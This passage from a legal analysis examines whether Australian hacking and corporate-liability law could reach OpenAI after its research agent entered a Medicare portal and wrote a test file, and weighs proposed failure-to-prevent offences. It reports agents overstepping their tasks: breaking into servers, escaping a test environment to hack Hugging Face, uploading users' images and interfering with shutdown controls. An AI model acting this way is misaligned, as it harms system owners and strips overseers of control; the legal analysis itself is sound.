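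Since at least 2018, the portal had saved a dated image to a temporary folder on the server each time a visitor requested a chart. Martin suggests that these images may be the files Albanese says the agent wrote to the server. A visitor who requests a chart is using the site as intended, and nobody would call the saved image an unauthorised modification.

OpenAI's email makes that explanation unlikely for at least one file. It describes creating a test file and reading it back, which is a way to check whether one can write to a server and would be an odd description of a chart. Stone (2026), who spoke to people inside government about the incident, also writes in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* that the agent gained "high-level access to write files". If he is right, the file was probably somewhere the public could not normally reach. The modification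 would then be easier to prove than some of the reading, because open guest access might explain how a visitor saw a file but not how one wrote to a protected folder.

### Why the more serious offences fit less well

The offences in sections 477.1 to 477.3 carry heavier penalties, and none requires restricted data. A prosecutor who used one could avoid most of the argument about the guest entrance but would have to prove other things for which there is little evidence.

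Section 477.1 covers unauthorised access, modification or impairment by a person who intends to use it to commit or help commit a serious offence, meaning one punishable by at least five years in prison. The maximum penalty is the same as for the serious offence. The section would apply, for example, to someone who breaks into a bank's computers to commit fraud. OpenAI's agent was looking up figures on medical spending, and nobody has suggested that the company was planning a further crime.

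Section 477.2 comes closer to covering what the agent did, because of the test file. It carries up to ten years in prison for modifying data if the person knows the modification is unauthorised and is reckless about whether it will impair access to data or the data's reliability, security or operation. The modification does not have to cause any impairment. But recklessness requires awareness of a substantial risk, and it is hard to see how a small test file created one. It is even harder to show that anyone at OpenAI was aware of such a risk in June, because the company says it did not discover the incident until August.

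Section 477.3 covers the impairment of electronic communication and also carries a maximum of ten years in prison. *Hackers, Fraudsters and Botnets* gives the example of an attack that floods a server with email. There is no report that the agent stopped anyone from using the Medicare portal in June. The portal was offline in late September, but by then Services Australia had begun repairing the weakness.

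### The maximum fine for a company

Section 478.1 provides only for imprisonment, and a company cannot be imprisoned. However, section 4B of the Crimes Act 1914 allows a court to impose a fine instead of prison, or in addition to it. The maximum fine is five penalty units for each month of the maximum prison term, and five times that for a company. A penalty unit, the standard amount used to set fines in federal law, had been worth $330 since November 2024. The next increase for inflation was due on 1 July 2026, twelve days after the agent's visit.

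For an offence committed in June 2026, the calculation is:

- 24 months × 5 = 120 penalty units, or $39,600, for an individual
- 120 × 5 = 600 penalty units, or **$198,000**, for a company

This is the maximum for one offence. Prosecutors might bring several charges, for example one for reading the program files and another for creating the test file, but courts try not to punish the same conduct twice. Section 477.2 carries a maximum prison term of ten years, so the same formula gives a maximum fine of $990,000 for a company.

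OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day on the search through its agents' past runs, so the largest possible fine for a single offence under section 478.1 would have covered less than half a day of it. The digital duty of care bill, which Olivia Shen suggested as a benchmark for AI penalties, has a maximum penalty about 550 times as high. Under its terms, the rapid review was to consider whether existing penalties, as well as existing offences, were sufficient. The current fine is clearly too small to deter a company of OpenAI's size on its own. A new offence with the same two-year maximum sentence and no separate fine for companies would have the same weakness, however broadly Parliament defined the conduct.

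### The calls for prosecution and the government's answer

Demands for a prosecution began within days of Albanese's announcement. Toby Walsh wanted OpenAI charged, and told Information Age that the company could easily have prevented the intrusion, if necessary by disconnecting the computer from the internet. Dana McKay, an associate dean at RMIT University's School of Computing Technologies, said that leaving the hack unchallenged would "set a poor social precedent". She also thought it disingenuous to call the agent's behaviour misaligned, because "the models are programmed to overcome obstacles".

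Walsh and McKay make a good case that OpenAI was careless. Developers who train a model to persist when something blocks it should expect it to try other ways into a website, and should monitor it or limit where it can go. But section 478.1 does not punish carelessness, and a company that should have expected an intrusion did not necessarily intend one. Walsh and McKay's arguments are therefore better reasons to change the law than to use the existing offence.

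Some of the public anger was about OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach. Stone argues that telling the government was OpenAI's responsibility, whatever the software did on its own. The hacking offence concerns only the access itself, so how quickly a company reports an intrusion does not affect whether it committed the offence.

Albanese at first led people to expect a case, saying in September, "There will obviously be legal consequences on it." The inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to an Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast, *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). While investigations continued, Services Australia would not say whether it would pursue the matter with law enforcement. OpenAI did not respond when Information Age asked whether it expected to have broken any laws.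 No one has publicly confirmed a referral to the Australian Federal Police, and the police have made no public statement about an investigation.

According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian reported on 10 November that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties. Ministers have given no reason. PM&C gives none in the executive summary or recommendations of the rapid review, which cover future safeguards rather than OpenAI's guilt. It is unclear who made the decision. Ministers do not ordinarily decide whom to charge with federal crimes. The Commonwealth Director of Public Prosecutions runs federal prosecutions independently, and considers whether the evidence gives a reasonable prospect of conviction and whether a prosecution would be in the public interest.

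The evidence could have failed the first test because of the doubt over restricted data, but the more likely obstacle is fault. Hattie called AI agents "a poor fit for offences of this kind". He expected a prosecutor to find it "very difficult" to prove that the company had the required state of mind when the agent did something its operator neither directed nor foresaw. On public interest, a prosecutor would have to weigh the need to deter other companies against a modest fine, the lack of known harm to patients and the fact that OpenAI had reported the incident itself.

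The government's own language would not have helped a prosecution. The Prime Minister's November media release, which Bot Mutiny quotes, refers to "a rogue AI agent" that "had infiltrated government websites". "Infiltrated" implies a break-in, so the government had evidently not accepted that the agent merely used access that had been left open. But "rogue" implies that OpenAI had lost control of the agent, which would be the company's best defence to a charge requiring intention. The Guardian's report does not rule out a later charge, because the Crimes Act generally sets no time limit on prosecuting offences with penalties this large.

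## Why a company's guilty mind is hard to prove when an AI agent acts

If prosecutors took up the case and proved that the Medicare data was restricted, they would still have to prove OpenAI's state of mind. The company could reply with an argument open to almost any developer whose agent does something unexpected:

1. Section 478.1 requires a person who intended to cause the access and knew that it was unauthorised.
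2. An AI agent is not a person in law, so it had neither the intention nor the knowledge.
3. No human being at the company intended the access or knew of it.
4. A company has no intention or knowledge apart from that of its people.
5. Therefore nobody had the state of mind that the offence requires.

The conclusion follows if all four premises are true. The offence's requirements and an AI agent's lack of legal personality are hard to dispute. Evidence would have to show what OpenAI's staff knew. Lawyers disagree about whether a company can have a guilty mind when none of its people does.

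### Why the agent cannot supply the guilty mind

The Attorney-General's Department says in *Division 5 Fault elements*, part of its guide to the Code for practitioners, that the Code assumes guilt requires "conscious advertence" to the physical elements of an offence. This means the accused must actually have had those elements in mind.

Even unreasonable ignorance can therefore be a defence. Under section 9.1 of the Code, as published by the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, a person is not guilty if ignorance of a fact meant they lacked the required intention, knowledge or recklessness. The court may consider whether the ignorance was reasonable, but only to help it decide whether the person was really ignorant. Burke wanted nobody to be able to say they didn't know the computer was loaded, but a defendant who can truthfully say so has a complete defence to a charge under section 478.1.

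Blaine Hattie, the lawyer who called AI agents "a poor fit" for these offences, told Information Age that an agent "cannot hold intent or knowledge at all" because the law does not recognise it as a person. The prosecution therefore has to look for the guilty mind in the person or company that deployed the agent.

*The Phantom Agent*, a law article published by Stanford, challenges part of this. It argues that courts infer, impute and sometimes invent intent to assign blame and manage risk, and that legal intent has never been simply a record of what someone was thinking. On this view, courts could also define an AI system's intent by its function. This fairly describes how courts often work. But a court that accepted the argument would still have no defendant, because the agent cannot stand trial and the Code has no rule that transfers a program's intention to the company that runs it.

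### What OpenAI's staff knew in June

OpenAI says it discovered the Medicare access on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, by Stone's count. If that is right, its staff learned of the access too late to have intended it. A spokesperson said the models had taken "actions we did not intend".

Those are the company's statements, and no court has tested them. A prosecutor would look for alerts, internal messages or earlier incidents that someone had noticed. The attacks on other websites in May would matter. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) cites a New York Times count of at least four additional incidents this year. If an engineer had seen an agent attack a website in May and then launched the June run with the same model and the same freedom, the company's claim to have been surprised would be much weaker.

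No published evidence shows that anyone saw it. OpenAI says it found the Australian incidents by searching old training records after the Hugging Face attack in July, so staff may have missed the May attempts as well. An engineer who knew that agents sometimes attack websites would have known only of a risk, and section 478.1 requires more than that.

### Whose acts count as the company's

Part 2.5 of the Code sets out the rules of corporate criminal responsibility. It applies the Code to companies as it does to individuals, with the changes that a company's nature makes necessary. A company can be guilty of any federal offence, including one punishable only by prison.

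Under section 12.2, a physical element of an offence counts as the company's if an "employee, agent or officer" commits it while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their job or authority. "Agent" here is an old legal term for someone who acts on another's behalf, such as a broker who signs contracts for a client, so the word doesn't by itself make an AI agent's acts OpenAI's. Other parts of the Code confirm this meaning: section 12.6 describes an employee, agent or officer as a "person", and section 12.3 refers to what the agent "believed on reasonable grounds". The Attorney-General's Department's *Division 12* also says that for most offences a company can act only through a human agent.

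OpenAI's employees launched the model and gave it internet access as part of their jobs. If their work contributed substantially to the agent's access to the Medicare website, they caused that access, and section 12.2 attributes their conduct to the company. The prosecution can treat the AI agent as something the employees used, but it still has to prove that the company had the required state of mind.

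### How the Code gives a company intention or knowledge

Under section 12.3, a company has the required intention, knowledge or recklessness if it "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted the commission of the offence". The section lists four ways to prove this:

- The board of directors carried out the conduct with the required fault, or authorised or permitted the offence.
- A "high managerial agent" did so. This is someone senior enough that their conduct can fairly be taken to represent the company's policy. The company escapes if it proves that it exercised due diligence to prevent it.
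- The company had a culture that directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to non-compliance with the law in question.
- The company failed to create and maintain a culture that required compliance.

The two provisions on corporate culture seem the most promising against an AI developer. The Code defines culture as "an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice", and the culture need only exist in the part of the company where the activity takes place. A research team that routinely ignored warnings about its agents could have such a culture even if the company's published policies were strict. To decide whether it did, a court can consider whether staff reasonably expected a senior manager to approve of the offence.

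A company's guilty mind is hard to prove because the company must have authorised or permitted an *offence*. The Attorney-General's Department's *12.3 Fault elements other than negligence* takes "permitted" to mean giving permission, which is more than failing to prevent something. It concludes that the "better view" is that a company cannot have intention, knowledge or recklessness unless one of its human agents had it first. A bad corporate culture can make the company answerable for an employee's guilty mind, but the employee must still have had one.

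The guide cites a different reading of the section by Eric Colvin, a law professor, who holds that the fault can lie in the company's culture "even though it is not present in any individual". The guide argues against this reading with the example of a building company that neglects safety, and whose crane driver breaks the safety rules and kills a worker. The company could be guilty of manslaughter by negligence. On Colvin's reading, its poor safety culture might also count as an intention to kill, and nothing would then separate corporate manslaughter from corporate murder.

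That is a good objection, and it applies to AI as well. If a weak compliance culture were enough to prove intention, a developer that had supervised its agents badly would be guilty of deliberate hacking. But the guide's reading leaves a gap, because it requires a human offence that the company permitted, such as a salesman bribing an official. When an AI agent enters a server and no employee expected it to, no human has committed an offence, so the culture provisions cannot apply.

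The guide is official advice and does not bind a court. The department that wrote it is now considering reform under Recommendation 8, and has known for years that these rules are difficult. The Australian Law Reform Commission (2020) reviewed Part 2.5 at the request of Christian Porter, then Attorney-General, who cited the regime's complexity and "its challenges as a mechanism for attributing corporate criminal liability".

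### Why commission by proxy does not obviously help

Criminal law has long had a rule for people who use an innocent person to commit a crime. The Attorney-General's Department's *11.3 Innocent agency* illustrates it with an English case from 1840. A mother who wanted her baby dead gave the nurse poison, told her it was medicine and asked her to give it to the baby. The nurse didn't, but her five-year-old son found the bottle and gave the baby a fatal dose. The law treated the child's act as the mother's, and she was guilty of murder.

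Like the child, an AI agent acts without criminal responsibility. But section 11.3 of the Code, the modern federal rule, has two requirements that are hard to meet. The accused must procure the conduct of "another person", and an AI agent is not a person. The accused must also have every fault element of the offence. The mother intended to kill, whereas OpenAI says it wanted figures on medical spending.

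A court might read "person" to include an AI agent, though courts are usually reluctant to widen criminal offences in that way. Doing so would achieve little. A criminal who told an agent to break into a hospital's computers would have caused the access himself, with the necessary intention, so the prosecution wouldn't need section 11.3. If a company didn't expect its agent to break in, the section wouldn't apply because the company would lack the required fault. A charge of aiding the offence would also fail, because section 11.2 requires another person to have committed it.

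### Whether design choices show intention

Some critics reject the claim that nobody at the company intended the break-in. The programmer and blogger mortoray (2026), in *Why aren't AI companies being charged for hacking?*, argues that the companies "absolutely intended this behaviour" and use their models' unpredictability as cover. Developers choose the text a model learns from, the behaviour to reward in training, the tools to provide and how to configure the model. Companies whose agents have broken into websites also advertise their models for security work, which includes finding ways into computer systems. Their internal records would show what they were trying to build, but they keep those records private.

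Dana McKay's remark that developers program models "to overcome obstacles" supports the same conclusion. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) make a related point in the title of their paper, *Intentionality is a Design Decision*. They want a standard way to measure how far an AI system functions like an intentional actor. A developer that knew its model scored highly would find it harder to claim that the model's persistence was a surprise.

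A company's training choices are useful evidence of what it intended, because courts routinely infer intention from conduct. If a man trains a dog to attack strangers and releases it in a crowd, a jury is likely to conclude that he wanted it to attack someone. But a company can intend a model to have a capability without intending a particular use of it. It can train a model to find security flaws so that clients can repair them, and reward persistence because most obstacles on the internet are harmless, such as a broken link or a badly designed form. Neither choice means the company wanted the model to enter a Medicare server.

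Mortoray also argues that intent carries over when someone tries to hack one system and ends up in another. That reasoning applies to a burglar who breaks into the wrong house, but not when the original target had agreed to the test, because there was no guilty intention to carry over. It also doesn't fit the Medicare agent, whose task was research.

A prosecutor could also argue that the Code's definition of intention covers unwanted results, if a person knows they will occur "in the ordinary course of events". Helen Toner's *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) gives this argument some support. Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, was writing in July about two OpenAI models that had escaped confinement and hacked another company. A prosecutor might say that if such a hack was only a matter of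 time, it was part of the ordinary course of events.

That argument is weak for any single run, because so few runs went wrong. OpenAI was searching billions of runs and by October had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents. Even if there were two billion runs and each of 100 affected organisations accounted for a thousand that went wrong, that would be one run in 20,000. An engineer who started the Medicare run could not have expected it to end in a break-in. Toner's article also appeared more than a month after the Medicare access, so it is not evidence of what anyone at OpenAI foresaw.

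### Elise Bant's theory of corporate intention

Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, argues that a company's state of mind need not belong to any person. Under her theory, Systems Intentionality, companies "manifest" their states of mind through the systems, policies and practices they actually follow (Bant, 2025, in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*). She means that the systems both reveal the state of mind and constitute it. A court can therefore interpret the system from the outside, as it might interpret a contract, and work out what a company that operated this way intended or knew without having to find a guilty executive.

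Two High Court of Australia judges used similar reasoning in a civil case, *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). A college offered courses that students paid for with government loans. It removed enrolment safeguards against the known risk that unwitting or unsuitable people would enrol and stay enrolled until the college could claim the fees. All the judges found the college's conduct unconscionable, according to Sparke Helmore's *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability*.

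Justice Gordon wrote that corporations "'think' and act through systems". Justice Edelman's "systems liability" likewise allows a court to find a company's state of mind without evidence about the individuals responsible. Bant notes that neither judge limited the reasoning to consumer law, and thinks two other judges arguably endorsed Gordon's analysis. Soon after the judgment, Bant (2024), in *HCA on unconscionable conduct and accessory liability*, suggested that the reasoning could apply "across civil and criminal law". Pursuit's *The game is up for corporate fraudsters* extends the reasoning's implications to wrongdoing through the use of AI.

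The theory suits automated systems because it doesn't depend on any person having made the decision. In *Rethinking Public Responsibility*, Bant applies it as a thought experiment to Robodebt, an automated Australian government scheme that unlawfully demanded repayments from people on welfare. Ministers and senior officials blamed mistakes, ignorance and incompetence, but Bant finds signs in the system as a whole of a culpable organisational state of mind that goes well beyond those individual failings. A prosecutor could ask a court to look at OpenAI's testing system in the same way.

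One obstacle to using Bant's theory is legal. Section 2.1 says that Chapter 2 of the Code, which includes Part 2.5, contains "all the general principles of criminal responsibility", so a court cannot simply import the theory from consumer law and would have to base it on section 12.3. The four methods of proof in that section are only examples, since the section introduces them with "include", and a "course of conduct or practice" sounds much like a system. The University of Western Australia's *Catching corporate fraud* also says that Bant's model draws on Australia's corporate culture reforms. A court could therefore adopt the theory, but it would have to reject the guide's view that a human agent must be at fault. Bant accepts that the High Court's endorsement was "necessarily partial and constrained", and no decided Australian criminal case applies the theory to an AI agent.

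The other obstacle is that OpenAI's system may not show intent. OpenAI's conduct somewhat resembles the college's, since it ran the June model without the safeguards usual in public products. But the college removed safeguards against a risk it knew about, and that risk then caused the harm. It is not publicly known what OpenAI's missing safeguards would have prevented, or whether anyone realised that agents might enter other people's servers without them. On the known facts, the system shows that OpenAI was willing to run powerful agents with little supervision. A court could call that careless or even reckless without finding that the company intended to break into a government website.

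Hattie's prediction that fault would be "very difficult" to prove therefore seems right about what happened in June. His comments to Information Age did not address Bant's theory or cases where a developer keeps running agents after they have misbehaved. The prosecution's position is stronger on those points.

### A first breach and a second

Suppose a company gives a research agent access to the internet, and in March the agent breaks into a government database. Nobody at the company has known an agent to do this before. The company discovers the breach in April, and senior staff read a report that explains how it happened. In June the company runs a similar agent with the same tools and no better monitoring, and that agent breaks into a second database.

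In March the company had neither intention nor knowledge. It was not reckless either, because nobody was aware of a substantial risk. A prosecutor could argue only that it was negligent.

Recklessness is much easier to prove in June. Senior staff knew that this kind of agent had broken into a database and that nothing had changed since. The court would still have to decide whether the risk was substantial, which depends on how often such agents misbehave, and whether taking it was unjustifiable given what the company knew. If better monitoring was cheap and the research was not urgent, the company would struggle to justify the risk. If it had added monitoring and restricted the agent's access to websites, a second breach might be bad luck.

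Even so, the June breach would probably not satisfy section 478.1. Under section 5.4, proof of intention or knowledge also proves recklessness, but proof of recklessness does not prove intention or knowledge. Section 12.3(5) applies the same principle to companies, so if an offence requires more than recklessness, it is not enough to prove that the board or a senior manager recklessly permitted it. The directors could read the April report, decide that better monitoring cost too much and approve the next run, and they might still have been only reckless.

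Section 12.3(5) mentions only the board and high managerial agents, so a prosecutor might instead rely on corporate culture, arguing that a company that carried on after March had no culture of compliance with the hacking law. In its guide, the department infers that the same limit applies to corporate culture, but concedes that the Code is not explicit. If a court disagreed with the department, the culture provisions would be the prosecution's best chance, especially combined with Bant's theory.

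The number of runs might also turn knowledge of a risk into something close to intention. If a company's own records showed that its agents broke into about one website in every million runs, and it then launched a billion more without changing anything, it should expect about a thousand break-ins. No engineer would know which runs would go wrong, but the managers who approved the whole programme would be aware that break-ins would occur in the ordinary course of events and that the website owners hadn't agreed to them. This is the best argument for applying section 478.1 to an autonomous agent. The question would be new for a court, and a defence lawyer would reply that the section requires intention to cause *the* access charged, and that awareness of a statistical rate is not awareness of any particular break-in.

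| Fault | First breach, in March | Second breach, in June, with no new precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Intention and knowledge | Absent | Doubtful, unless managers knew that break-ins would follow |
| Recklessness | Absent | Likely, if the risk was substantial and unjustifiable |
| Negligence | Possible | Likely |
| Fault required by section 478.1 | Not met | Probably not met |

On the public evidence, the Medicare incident is closer to the March breach. It came before the Hugging Face attack, and the attempts in May count against OpenAI only if someone there had noticed them. The position is different now because OpenAI has examined its own failures, and PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* reports that Anthropic's models entered three other organisations' systems. A developer can learn of a risk from a competitor's accident, but only if the accident is similar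 enough. The Hugging Face agents escaped from a test environment meant to keep them off the internet, whereas the Medicare agent had internet access from the start.

### Why proof of negligence would not be enough

Negligence avoids most of these problems because nobody needs to have been aware of the danger. Section 12.4 allows a court to consider the company's conduct as a whole and add together the failings of any number of employees, agents and officers. One engineer might give an AI agent too much access, another might switch off an alert, and a manager might assume that somebody else was reading the logs. The company can be negligent even if none of them was individually negligent. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *12.4 Negligence*, the company is compared with a reasonable corporate actor, so it cannot use the limited abilities of its staff as an excuse.

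The section names two kinds of evidence. The first is inadequate management, control or supervision of employees, agents or officers. Parliament wrote this about people, but the department says the list is not exhaustive, and a company that fails to supervise its software has usually also failed to supervise the staff who run it. The second is a failure to provide adequate systems for passing relevant information to the right people. OpenAI had records of the Medicare access for weeks before its security team noticed. The delay didn't cause the June access, but it suggests warnings from earlier runs could also have gone unread.

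Toby Walsh considered the failings elementary, telling Information Age that supervising agents with internet access was "AI agent governance 101". But criminal negligence requires a "great falling short" of reasonable care and a high risk, not just poor practice. OpenAI could say that break-ins were very rare and that its staff had no similar case to learn from. McKay noted that the media were calling the incident the first known autonomous AI attack on a foreign government. The case for criminal negligence in June is therefore arguable, and it would be much stronger against a developer that took no new precautions afterwards.

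Neither case would lead to a conviction under section 478.1, because negligence is not one of its fault elements. According to the department's guide, negligence has few uses in criminal law outside unlawful killing and injury. Prosecutors would need an offence that Parliament had written for the purpose to convict a developer for carelessly letting an agent into someone else's computer.

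## The proposed offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model

Under a failure-to-prevent offence, prosecutors could charge a developer without proving that anyone there intended a break-in. The company would be guilty because it did too little to stop harm it had a duty to prevent. Australia and Britain already have such offences, and the Attorney-General's Department, which leads the work on Recommendation 8, was designing another when the Medicare incident became public. But all of these offences require a company to prevent a crime by a person.

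### The Australian offence on foreign bribery

The closest Australian precedent is section 70.5A of the Criminal Code, in force since 8 September 2024. The *Crimes Legislation Amendment (Combatting Foreign Bribery) Act 2024* added it to the Code. A company commits the offence if an associate bribes a foreign public official for the company's profit or gain. The bribe can take place abroad if it would be a crime in Australia. An associate may be an officer, employee, agent, contractor or subsidiary, or anyone else who performs services for the company.

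Absolute liability applies, so the company's own state of mind is irrelevant. If an engineering firm hires a sales agent overseas and he bribes a port official to win it a contract, the firm is guilty even if nobody at head office knew. A court can convict the firm even if the agent has not been convicted.

The firm's main defence is to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it had "adequate procedures" designed to prevent such bribery, for example background checks on agents and audits of their payments. Procedures can be adequate even if an agent got around them, because otherwise the defence would never succeed. The responsible minister must publish guidance on what companies can do, and according to JD Supra, which publishes law firms' commentary, the guidance sets out six principles.

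The maximum fine is the greatest of:

- 100,000 penalty units
- three times the benefit the associate obtained, if the court can work out its value
- 10% of the company's annual turnover, if the court cannot

A penalty unit is now $364, so 100,000 units come to $36.4 million. At the $330 rate that applied in June, they would have come to $33 million, about 167 times the maximum fine for a company under section 478.1. The turnover test could produce a far larger fine because it covers the whole corporate group, including sales outside Australia. A group that sold $20 billion worth of services in a year could face a fine of $2 billion. If Parliament copied this formula for AI, turnover would often set the maximum, because a court could hardly put a dollar value on what an agent gained from a list of server files.

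### The British offences and the plan for modern slavery

The $364 figure comes from *Strengthening Australia’s legislative response to modern slavery in supply chains* (2026), an August consultation paper from the Attorney-General's Department. The government had announced in July that it would create an offence of failing to prevent modern slavery. The paper is the best available guide to how the department might approach an AI offence, although the slavery proposal is not law either. The paper lists the British offences alongside section 70.5A.

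| Offence | Crime that another person commits | What the company can prove in its defence |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, foreign bribery: Criminal Code, section 70.5A | Bribing a foreign official for the company's profit or gain | Adequate procedures |
| Britain, bribery: Bribery Act 2010, section 7 | Bribing anyone to win business or an advantage for the company | Adequate procedures |
| Britain, tax evasion: Criminal Finances Act 2017, sections 45 and 46 | Helping someone else to evade British or foreign tax | Reasonable procedures, or that it was reasonable to have none |
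| Britain, fraud: Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, section 199 | Fraud intended to benefit a large company or its clients | Reasonable procedures, or that it was reasonable to have none |
| Australia, modern slavery (proposed) | Slavery, servitude, forced labour or debt bondage in the company's supply chain | Reasonable steps |

In acts passed after 2010, the British Parliament changed the wording of the defence from "adequate" procedures to what was reasonable in the circumstances. "Adequate" can suggest that the procedures worked, which is awkward because every prosecution follows a failure. Recommendation 8 also uses "reasonable".

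Before Parliament adopted section 70.5A, the Australian Law Reform Commission's 2020 report, *Corporate Criminal Responsibility*, recommended that the government consider using failure-to-prevent offences against Australian companies' misconduct overseas. These offences would still require a person to commit the underlying crime. The report also proposed an offence more relevant to AI, for companies whose breaches of civil penalty rules form a system of conduct or a pattern of behaviour. A prosecutor could then rely on how the company operated as a whole. But this offence would depend on civil penalty rules, and Parliament has not yet passed any for AI safety.

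The commission also looked at deferred prosecution agreements, under which prosecutors suspend a case while the company pays a penalty and fixes its systems. Bills from 2017 and 2019 that included them lapsed. The Attorney-General's Department raised the idea again in its August paper, which acknowledges a perception that companies could "buy" their way out of a conviction. For an AI developer, though, an agreement could require better monitoring of its agents, which a fine alone would not.

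### Why an AI model does not fit the pattern

An AI model cannot be the associate in section 70.5A, because an associate must be a person and must commit the crime of bribery. If OpenAI's agent had paid a bribe without any human intending it, there would have been no offence for the company to prevent. Simply replacing "bribery" with "hacking" in section 70.5A would leave the same problem for the Medicare incident.

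The associate's crime also makes the existing offences fairer than they might seem. Even if the company knew nothing, the prosecution has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that somebody acting for it intended to corrupt an official. That crime defines what the company has to prevent. Without an associate's crime, "harmful conduct" has no settled meaning, and there may be no guilty mind anywhere in the case.

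葉 (2026), in *澳洲擬祭刑責防範 AI 危害 未設防線恐涉犯罪*, a Taiwanese news report, says the Australian idea goes further than the British model because it would punish companies for a model's harmful output even if no existing crime, such as bribery, was involved. Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* calls it a world first. That may be too strong, since Finance.ua's *Австралія хоче запровадити кримінальну відповідальність для розробників ШІ*, a Ukrainian report based on ABC News, says Italy already has similar legislation for some uses of dangerous AI without proper control.

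### Three ways to replace the missing crime

Parliament could punish a company when its model does something that would be a crime if a person did it. Section 70.5A already uses a similar legal fiction, but about where the conduct happened rather than who did it. It treats a bribe paid abroad as a "notional offence" if the same conduct would have been a crime in Australia.

Under the as-if rule, companies and courts would know which acts count, because the crimes already exist. But most serious crimes require a state of mind, so the court would have to decide what an imaginary person was thinking. A human who made the Medicare server carry out instructions would probably have known that this was unauthorised, but the court would be drawing that conclusion about someone who didn't exist. Parliament could tell the court to ignore the state of mind, but then a model's accidental entry into a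 protected folder would count as hacking. The rule would also leave unresolved the dispute about whether the Medicare data was restricted.

**Listing the harms.** Parliament could instead name the results that a developer must take reasonable steps to prevent, such as death, serious injury, unauthorised access to a computer, or interruption of an essential service. The prosecution would not need to say what the model intended. The slavery proposal similarly covers only specified forms of exploitation, although all of those are already crimes.

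Known incidents suggest what a list of harms might contain. *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026) reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 incidents with autonomous agents since 2022, including deleted databases, cyber intrusions, unauthorised financial transactions and interference with shutdown controls. A list based on past incidents would still miss new kinds of harm, and interference with a shutdown control might be dangerous before it has hurt anyone. Britain hasn't settled this either. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) puts the need to define harms and acceptable risks first in its list of gaps in AI regulation.

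A company could commit the offence by running a dangerous model without proper precautions, whether or not any harm resulted. Workplace safety law partly works this way, since an employer can break it by leaving a machine unguarded even if no one is hurt. Ed Santow, an industry professor at the University of Technology Sydney, told Dynamic Business that under workplace law unreasonable conduct draws a civil penalty and reckless disregard for safety can lead to criminal charges.

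Under this approach, two companies that take the same risk are equally guilty, even if only one company's agent happens to find a weak server. But authorities would find it hard to discover an unsafe system that had caused no incident. The approach would also overlap with criminal penalties for breaking the AI Standards, and depart from the wording of Recommendation 8, which concerns steps to prevent "that harm".

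The jurisdiction rule in section 70.5A can cover a foreign company's conduct overseas if a result that forms part of the offence occurs in Australia. Under that rule, an offence that required unauthorised access to an Australian computer could apply to a company running a model in California. If the offence punished only the unsafe system, it would include no such result, and Parliament would need a different rule to cover most of the leading developers.

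Of the three approaches, a short list of harms seems best for a failure-to-prevent offence. The as-if rule brings back the requirement of a guilty mind, which the new offence was meant to remove. The unsafe-system approach fits better with the safety rules, under which a regulator could inspect companies before an incident.

### How serious the harm must be

Recommendation 8 probably requires actual harm, because a company must fail to prevent "that harm". But it also refers to a model that "engages in harmful conduct", and conduct can be of a harmful kind without hurting anyone on a particular occasion, as when a car runs a red light at an empty crossing. Parliament would have to decide whether the offence requires actual harm.

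Whether the Medicare incident would meet the harm threshold depends on how Parliament defines it. The incident would qualify if unauthorised access is itself a listed harm. If the offence requires serious loss, a prosecutor would have to rely on the costs of the forensic investigation and of taking the portal offline, which are modest by the standards of criminal law.

The offence could also let a court add small harms together, as section 12.4 lets it add together the failings of several employees. Mawson reports that OpenAI disclosed 53 cases in which its agents had uploaded users' images to external platforms. One such upload might not justify a criminal trial, but 53 from the same weakness look more like a failure of the company's system.

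### Which companies are "responsible for developing" a model

OpenAI trained and ran the June model, so the phrase clearly covers the company. Other cases are less clear. A software firm might take a free model, train it further on medical billing and remove a safeguard. Both the original developer and the firm would then have helped develop the model a hospital uses. Parliament could hold both responsible, or only the company whose work led to the harm. It would have to decide separately how far the law should reach companies that only operate a model.

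The department faced a similar problem with supply chains, where a retailer may be several contracts away from a factory that uses forced labour. Its paper suggests several possible links between company and crime: the company might have caused the crime, contributed substantially to it, made it easier, or made it possible. The last test would put almost no limit on an AI developer's liability, since a developer makes possible everything its model does. A substantial contribution would be a better test, because a developer that sold a well-protected model to a customer who then disabled the protections could argue that its contribution was small.

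The slavery offence would apply only to companies with annual revenue above $100 million. This threshold makes sense for supply chains, because large buyers have more influence over their suppliers, but less for AI, where a small company can give a capable free model access to the internet. A threshold based on what a model can do would reflect the danger better, though officials would have to keep revising it.

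### Who must prove that the steps were reasonable

Recommendation 8 does not specify who has to prove whether the company took reasonable steps. 葉 assumes that the company would have to prove that it did, as under section 70.5A. But the recommendation describes failure to take those steps as part of the offence, and the prosecution must prove every part beyond reasonable doubt unless Parliament provides otherwise.

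Who has to prove whether a company's monitoring was adequate could decide many cases. Suppose a court thinks it 60% likely that the monitoring was inadequate. The court would acquit the company if the prosecution had to prove inadequacy beyond reasonable doubt, but convict it if the company had to prove adequacy on the balance of probabilities.

The department argues that the company should bear the burden of proof because it usually holds the evidence of its precautions. This also applies to AI, since only the developer has the full logs and knows which alternatives it rejected. But the argument against shifting the burden is stronger for AI than for bribery. Prosecutors in a bribery case must at least prove that someone paid a bribe, whereas in an AI case they might have to prove only that a model caused harm. The company would then have to prove that it took adequate precautions, even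 though failing to take them is the only thing that would make it blameworthy.

The Criminal Code allows a middle option, called an evidential burden. The company would have to point to evidence suggesting a reasonable possibility that it took proper precautions, and the prosecution would then have to disprove this beyond reasonable doubt. The company would have to disclose some of its records but would not have to prove its case. This seems the fairest arrangement for an offence without a human criminal.

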